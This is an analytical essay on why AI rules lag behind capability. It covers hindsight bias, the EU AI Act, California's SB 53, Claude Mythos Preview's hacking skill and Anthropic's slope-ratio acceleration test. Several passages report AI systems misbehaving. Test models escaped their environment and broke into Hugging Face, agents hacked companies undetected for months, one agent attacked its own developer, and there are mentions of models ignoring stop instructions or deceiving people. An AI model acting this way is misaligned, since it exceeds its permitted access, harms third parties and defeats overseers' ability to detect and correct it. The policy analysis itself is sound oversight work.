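Organisations adjust too. The classic account is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the rubber seals in these joints, but engineers had found eroded seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the remaining safety margin was large enough, and carried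 on. Each decision made the next bad result easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were mostly following their procedures.

An AI developer could come to accept a growing problem in the same way. It might find that a model occasionally ignores an instruction to stop, confirm that this caused no harm, and list the behaviour as a known issue when the next model does it more often. But Vaughan studied a case that ended in disaster, and engineers often accept small deviations, in many cases correctly.

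One proposed remedy is the "retroactive" if-then commitment. An ordinary if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Supporters of the retroactive version consider what people would have promised some years ago and call on developers to keep that promise now. In 2020, for instance, someone might have called for a pause once AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Supporters argue that models have since done this or come close, so a pause is warranted even if people can dispute whether the condition has strictly been met.

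Asking where people would once have drawn the line is a good way to expose a standard that has slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. But the old line might have been a poor one. Someone in 2020 could have drawn it at a model that passes a law exam, an ability that turned out not to be dangerous in itself. It is also surprisingly hard to work out what people would have thought before they knew what happened next.

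### Were the warnings really there?

The best-known evidence for this difficulty comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. In its experiments, students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Some groups read only the account. Others were also told which outcome had occurred, but three out of four of these groups were given a false one.

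Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 to a line saying that British officers became cautious only after sharp setbacks, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

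Fischhoff then gave other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The effect was still 9.2 points. When students had to guess how uninformed people had answered, it was 8.7. People making a retroactive commitment have to set aside what they know in a similar way, so promises that developers wrote down at the time are much better evidence than reconstructed ones. An investigator reading old memos after an accident faces the same problem. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

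Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own forecasts shifted towards what had happened, as expected. But they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand, which is the opposite of the usual result. Investigators therefore need records from before the event, because they can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed amount.

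*Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two large collections of case histories from the European Environment Agency, covers hazards such as leaded petrol, second-hand smoke, and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. In the histories of health hazards, the agency finds that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the businesses responsible were slow and sometimes obstructive. It also blames poorly evaluated information, opposition from leading scientists, and institutions that favoured the status quo. So in many of these cases somebody recognised the danger early, but the people who could act on it did not recognise it or did not want to.

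The way the agency chose its cases limits what we can conclude from them. Every case in the first volume, from 2001, was one where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency also recruited authors who had already studied their cases extensively, so they had expertise but were perhaps not very detached. A collection like this can show how delay happens, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. For example, if scientists warned about 55 new technologies and only 10 proved harmful, just 18% of the warnings would be correct, but a study of those 10 alone would find a warning before every disaster.

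When asked for examples of needless precaution for the first volume, industry representatives supplied no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions prompted by saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science was unsettled for another third.

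They used a strict definition, counting a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, a famous false alarm in medicine, did not count because it led to no regulation. Even so, most of the list came from writers looking for overreaction, and real risks still outnumbered confirmed false alarms by about seven to one. This is reasonable evidence that environmental regulators rarely act on risks that do not exist.

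Experience with warnings in other fields is limited evidence about AI. Regulators who act on an early test score can expect more false alarms than those who wait for a lot of proof. False alarms can do harm, as in 1976, when the measures against swine flu led to some deaths. To learn how far to trust early warnings about AI, someone would have to record them as people make them, with dates and probabilities, and later count how many proved wrong.

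## How have gaps in AI rules come to light so far?

Without a record of that kind, the next best option is to reconstruct a few gaps from dated documents. Four cases are documented well enough to do this. For each, the useful facts are what the rule covered, when AI systems could first do what it missed, who warned about the gap and when, what made the gap hard to deny, and when the rule changed.

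### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, imposed heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. It had no provisions for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been responsible for the whole tool, including faults in a model it had neither trained nor inspected.

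Such models already existed. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, eleven months before the proposal. It could write essays, answer questions and produce simple code.

European lawmakers had been arguing about general-purpose models for a year when ChatGPT came out, although people often say it took them by surprise. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member governments, added an article on such systems to the draft AI Act, mainly to say that being general-purpose did not bring a system under the Act. France chaired the talks next and proposed real duties in the spring of 2022. On November 18, 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments' ambassadors agreed on a text that included a version of those duties but left the details for later.

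ChatGPT did, however, turn a drafting problem into a political priority. The European Parliament wrote its own duties for these models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the present system in December 2023, including extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The system's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release and 44 months after Slovenia's draft.

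The gap existed from the start because the draft Act sorted systems by purpose, and it would also have missed a much weaker model than GPT-3. The omission mattered more as models became more capable and more people used them. Lawmakers were lucky that negotiations were still open in late 2022, because they could add to the Act without amending a finished law. If they had passed it a year earlier, closing the gap would probably have taken longer.

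### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking. The company considered the model dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million in which these organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers set their own capability thresholds, so it did not specify a level of hacking skill at which they had to hold a model back. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, had complained about this two months earlier, while accusing OpenAI of breaking the law with another model. OpenAI disputed the accusation. According to Fortune (2026), Johnston described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

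Anthropic largely decided who could use Mythos Preview. Because it was cautious, the law was not really tested. A developer with the same model and a laxer framework could have released it to everyone, which is a strength gap unless one is content to leave such decisions to developers.

The first reactions to the model made the size of the change seem clearer than it is. The best public review of the evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates two skills that an attacker needs, which are finding a weakness in a program and writing an exploit (code that uses the weakness to crash the program or take control of it).

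The evidence is strong for exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combined score from roughly fifteen tests. The UK's AISI found that the model could take over a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had managed. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well and that its launch caused no catastrophe, but several of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, or tests on which both models were close to the maximum score.

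No public test of finding software vulnerabilities was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Later records would probably raise these figures, because a vulnerability can take a while to enter the public record after someone finds it.

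The count depends on how hard people search as well as how good their tools are, so this rise does not by itself prove a leap in capability. If the organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and found as many flaws per dollar as before, the count would have risen just as far without a better model. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort.

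There is also some evidence that earlier models could already do much of the work. The start-up AISLE says that even small, freely downloadable models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but several AI scanners had already checked the code, so any new tool would have found little.

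Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits and raised fewer false alarms, but that nobody can say how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

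April 2026 is a fair date for the jump in exploit writing. But if older models could find most of the flaws, the ability to find them existed earlier, and the spike in May mostly shows when somebody paid to use it. A regulator who waited for the spike would then have acted an unknown number of months late.

Growing capability clearly contributed more to this gap than to the one in Europe. It may also have made some rules that are not about AI outdated. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had these abilities, software makers would need to fix flaws much faster. Many security researchers give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, a custom that makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find and use the flaw first. Anthropic released the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on June 9, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and few legislatures can act in that time.

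### Models used inside companies

Developers often use a new model inside the company before they sell it, a practice called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that frontier AI laws cover this use poorly. Internal deployment was already a large part of how the leading companies worked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

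A model can be more dangerous inside the company that developed it than outside. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer could do. Outsiders also see much less of a model that only employees can use, because it doesn't prompt the user complaints and news stories that follow when a public product misbehaves.

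SB 53 does address internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess its risks, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". But the law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the months of use or how much the company relies on the results, so a developer can argue that it is still only experimenting. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions and leaves the same word undefined.

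European law reaches a similar result less directly. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market, which never happens with a purely internal model. However, an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. Employees nearly always use a model through a system of this kind, so Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most internal models, though this reading is untested. Even if they are right, the developer owes the detailed report on a model's abilities and risks only when the model goes on sale. For an internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's procedures.

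Another problem is that internal models change all the time. Each new version of a released product is an occasion to check it, but staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools with no release to mark the change. Under both the state laws and the EU's code of practice for these models, the developer largely decides when a change is big enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company could honestly call each adjustment minor.

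Regulators could get round some of this by asking for more information, but they need to know what to ask for. A bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The department could not easily know, though, which companies had an internal model worth asking about. New York, unlike California, requires large developers to register, but registration doesn't show what they are running.

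Kwon and Casper base all this on a close reading of legal texts and give no example of a company that escaped a duty this way. Charlotte Stix and colleagues had already raised similar concerns in a primer on governing internal deployment, published in April 2025, five months before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these events triggered the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, and the public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to announce it.

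OpenAI was still testing these models, so strictly speaking they were not in internal use. The trouble came even before the period the warnings had covered, which runs from the end of development to the start of sales. But the cause was much the same, because the main duties in these laws begin at release.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Constantin notes that the company wanted a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the July attack, but it would not obviously cover an agent attacking its own developer, which California says has also happened at OpenAI. The company separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal controls, so it had not ignored that danger,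 but requiring developers to guard against such attacks would not by itself require them to report one.

### California's SB 53 after one year

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents even when the model is not on sale. But state officials said the July attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The likely reason is the law's definition, under which loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A break-in that physically injures no one does not meet the injury condition, and a developer can dispute whether it meets the conditions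 for deception.

Capability had little to do with that wording. In September 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and Winshell (2025) soon reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. After the attack, Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

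Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. It is also uncertain whether SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, because it too required reports only of incidents that raised the risk of a much greater harm. But the bill did include a shutdown requirement and audits, and Newsom was asking for both two years later.

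*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53's first year, explains that lawmakers faced a dilemma. If they acted early, they might lock in rules that didn't work, and if they waited, people might get hurt. SB 53 was meant to resolve this by making companies produce evidence that later laws could draw on. In the law's first year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

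By its own standard, SB 53 has a mixed record. The most important evidence of 2026 came from companies that volunteered it and from the victim of an attack, not through the law. The reporting system may have produced more than outsiders can see, because incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public-records law, as the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley shows. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system works.

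Ziosi and colleagues still regard SB 53 as a critical first step. They say California needs better ways of evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. Some of the people involved have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives the incident reports. These moves are relevant when weighing the favourable view of SB 53, though they don't make it wrong.

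Outside watchdogs have also found it hard to enforce the promises companies make under California's AI safety law. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments that it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. If a law mainly requires companies to keep promises they wrote themselves, its effectiveness depends largely on how precise those promises are.

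The state's own response seems to have relied on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15, accusing it of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. This suggests that the suit doesn't rely on SB 53, but it is not conclusive, because California's unfair-competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

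The state alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the checking gap is severe, because OpenAI could not report an attack it hadn't noticed, and the state needed subpoenas to learn about incidents OpenAI already knew about.

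The lawsuit partly supports Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology, because California did not need an AI statute to sue OpenAI. But California could not sue until an attack had happened, and it sued almost four months later.

Meanwhile, early in September, Governor Newsom signed laws to certify independent organisations that assess AI models and to register AI auditors. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, then asked officials to advise whether large developers should have to host these assessors in their laboratories, whether every frontier model should have a kill switch, and whether reportable incidents should include loss of control of the kind that companies had just disclosed. The order said that some AI agents had worked for months to hack other companies before anyone detected them. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop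 new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The recommendations came out on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). To address the strength gap, the state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent testers would check models from training onwards, and developers would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

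The independent testing may prove more valuable than the shutdown power. If OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim, a kill switch would have gone unused for days because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. One group of AI auditors wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature instead of waiting. The July attack exposed the problem before the first yearly review of SB 53's definitions was due.

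### Old gaps and new dangers

In each of these cases, the wording of the rule had a gap from the start. The European draft did not address models without a fixed purpose, and SB 53 set no limit on hacking skill, left "extensively" undefined and tied loss of control to physical injury. These gaps became dangerous as models grew more capable. A model that can't break into computer systems is fairly harmless in a poorly secured test environment, whatever the law requires about reporting its escape.

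This is mildly good news, because people can find gaps in the text of a rule without measuring any model. Kwon and Casper needed little more than the statutes. In 2025, a legislative committee could have asked what SB 53 would require if a model broke into another company during testing, and would have found the answer by reading the definitions for an hour.

That exercise looks easier in hindsight than it was. Someone would have had to think of that particular scenario among hundreds. A careful reader can find gaps in any statute, most of which never matter, and legislators have neither the time nor the votes to close them all. Measurements of capability help to show which gaps have become dangerous. In April 2026, three months before the attack, for example, a reader who knew both that SB 53 tied loss of control to injury and that a model could write working exploits had good reason to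 worry.

### How long the delays were

The table dates each gap from when someone raised it in public, though others may well have raised it earlier. The date a gap became hard to deny is a judgement. For Mythos Preview, we use the month Epoch AI published its evidence, and for SB 53's definition of an incident, the month the press reported that the July attack had triggered nothing. We count a rule as changed once new duties apply, and we measure cases that are still open up to November 20, 2026.

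Four cases cannot establish how long such delays usually last. Three of them concern a single state law and two concern the same attack, so they are closer to two independent cases than four. Only the European delay has ended, and the California delays are still growing, so averaging them together would understate the total.

The table also includes only cases where the gap became public, so, like the European Environment Agency's histories, it cannot be used to estimate how often AI rules fail. Nor is it evidence that an earlier change would have prevented the July attack. A warning alone was not enough to change the rules quickly in any of these cases.

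| Gap | AI could do it by | Raised in public | Hard to deny | New duties apply | Months since raised | Months since hard to deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: no rules for general-purpose models | May 2020 | November 2021 | November 2022 | August 2025 | 44 | 32 |
| SB 53: no state limit on releasing a model with dangerous hacking skill | April 2026 or earlier | February 2026 | June 2026 | Not yet | 9 so far | 5 so far |
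| SB 53: weak coverage of models before release | 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 | Not yet | 19 so far | Almost 4 so far |
| SB 53: loss of control counts only if someone is hurt | July 2026 or earlier | September 2025 | August 2026 | Not yet | Almost 14 so far | 3 so far |

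## Can measurements show a change of pace while it is happening?

In each of those four cases, somebody found a fault in a particular rule. Evidence that AI capability as a whole has started to rise faster would be a more general warning. If the pace of progress doubles, a rule reviewed every two years must cover twice as much change between reviews, even if nobody has found anything wrong with its wording.

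### How a capability index works

To compare the pace of progress in different years, researchers need a scale that works across all of them, but single tests soon stop distinguishing between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard test, while a good model and a far better one both score 100% on an easy one. Models improve so fast that they spend little time between those extremes.

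A capability index combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built on this paper's method. The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. It assumes that each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and that the model's expected score depends on the gap between them:

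expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The formula is the same as the one for chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

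Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that best fit the observed scores. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on the same benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and model C takes only the hard one and scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B's ability is two units above A's and C's is two units above B's. This puts C four units above A, although the two never took the same test.

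Ho and colleagues linked about 200 models and 40 benchmarks in this way, using existing scores. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as in the Celsius scale. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index still needs some benchmarks that are hard enough for the best models. In the example, a model four units above the easy benchmark's difficulty would score 98.2%, and one six units above it would score 99.8%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference of less than two points. Between models A and B, the same two-unit gap in ability made a difference of 38 points.

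### The speed-up of 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. It dated the change to April 2024 and put the acceleration at 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

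Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Epoch AI dated the change with 20 months of later data. Someone could probably have detected it sooner, though not in April 2024, because a change in trend shows only in the models that come after it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the finding more thoroughly by fitting eight curves to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line, which means a constant pace, to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

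A flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster. The broad conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

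Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, so there was no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not been training them for those conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

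Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate because several of the upward-bending curves forecast about equally well. This is a serious limitation for a legislator, because the curves are nearly identical for past years but predict very different capabilities three years from now. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. They are weak evidence about skills such as planning a fraud or designing a pathogen.

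### Do the points always mean the same thing?

Some critics go further and argue that these scores can only rank models, not measure how much better one is than another. If they are right, it makes no sense to call progress 90% faster.

The critics are right that the sizes of the gaps between models depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which researchers chose by convention. A somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. This would hardly change the order of the models, but it might change the measured pace.

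Whether time horizons show progress speeding up or slowing down can depend on the unit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents them as evidence that progress is accelerating, with the horizon now doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew by 86 minutes in the first year and 630 in the second, about seven times as much. But the same figures show a slowdown if progress is measured in doublings, since there were about 4.5 in the first year and 3 in the second. Three models from one company cannot establish a trend in either unit.

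The mix of benchmarks may also distort an index. After 2024, researchers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these, so adding them to the index can make recent progress look faster. METR's measure could have a similar flaw, because it combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones may separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures agree partly because the choice of tests distorts both. WeirdML's steady line fits this explanation about as well as it fits Epoch AI's.

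Progress probably did speed up in 2024, since new training methods arrived around then, but the 90% figure deserves little weight. A review trigger doesn't need an exact figure, though. If an index has risen steadily for years and then changes pace, either the models or the tests have changed, and both are good reasons to review rules that assumed the old trend.

### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

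Anthropic has already used an index in this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's testing, introduced a check for acceleration. Out of concern about recursive self-improvement, Anthropic had promised in its safety framework to treat a model as crossing a capability threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

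Anthropic used to rule out an AI-driven acceleration by showing that its models failed at certain research tasks. By April 2026, the models beat the best human results on all of those tasks, so the company needed other evidence. It reasoned that AI could not have sped up progress if overall progress had not accelerated, and that any acceleration would need an explanation.

Anthropic made its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then plotted its record-setting models by date and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen break and one after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

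The size of the increase depends heavily on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line then includes only two models, released two months apart. If Mythos Preview had come out two months later with the same score, that line would have been about half as steep.

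Anthropic tested how fragile the result was by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It described the ratio as relatively stable, but said that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. This is the right check for an alarm that has to work without hindsight, but in its section on the test, Anthropic explains the purpose without giving the results. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

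Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct was that staff had traced the gains to advances made by human researchers, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that it could support this reason least in public because the details were commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

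Anthropic also pointed to timing: "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own contribution to research will appear only in its successors. That is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also means the test cannot warn about the model being assessed, because the index can show that a model has sped up research only after the company has built the next one.

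Anthropic also argued that more productive staff do not speed up progress by the same amount, partly because testing promising ideas takes computing power. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling its pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

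This argument depends on how strongly productivity affects the speed of progress, which is uncertain. If the speed equals productivity raised to some power, and doubling that speed takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, then the power is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. With a power of 0.4, a fourfold gain would speed it up by 74%, and less than a sixfold gain would double it. The fourfold estimate is also doubtful, since Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

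The last reason was that staff had looked into several early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview and found them overstated. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person specified. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its own experience with the model, which it found was not close to replacing its researchers, rather than on the index. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools.

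METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found problems with this sort of evidence in an earlier assessment, of Claude Opus 4.6, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most sceptical answer they could give to the key question was that the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

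METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction. According to the summary of its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of outside evidence. That evidence included METR's own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

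### A jump or a faster trend?

The slope ratio could not show whether Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend or a single jump, but later models gave better evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead at the old pace. Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so it had no effect on the slope ratio. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took Opus 4.7's score as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. That is plausible and would explain why a model from the smaller Opus line stayed on the trend. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research.

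Claude Opus 4.8 was also on the old line, but in July Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above it. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of pace, though it called the evidence inconclusive. It had a firmer view by September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 said that recent models had improved at about the old pace and that the jump now looked like "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

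So it took almost five months to tell a jump from a faster trend, even though the developer had far more data than any regulator. Anyone extrapolating from the steepest slope in April would have expected progress more than four times as fast as before. Even the September reading is imprecise, with a 95% range for Mythos 5.1 of 158.2 to 169.0. At the old pace, crossing that range would have taken more than nine months.

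Other evidence from the same months points towards some acceleration. Anthropic's August risk report described early signs of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because of recent cybersecurity incidents, the company also raised its estimate of a different risk, that of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complained that the report repeatedly conceded objections of this kind without changing its conclusions.

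According to the September card, Anthropic's internal indicators lag and might miss a very recent acceleration. Anthropic also thought its AI models had become a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If each advance is getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the index rises in a straight line. A regulator watching only the index would not see how much progress had come to depend on AI.

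A single index can also miss a change in one important skill. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found that it did especially well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a result consistent with an above-trend gain in skills relevant to AI research. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on open-ended work that required judgement. It also did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's test of diagnosing real problems from the company's own records, although it scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on the index.

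### How quickly could an alarm work?

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection, and have studied it for decades because factories need to know quickly when a machine has started to drift. A common method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

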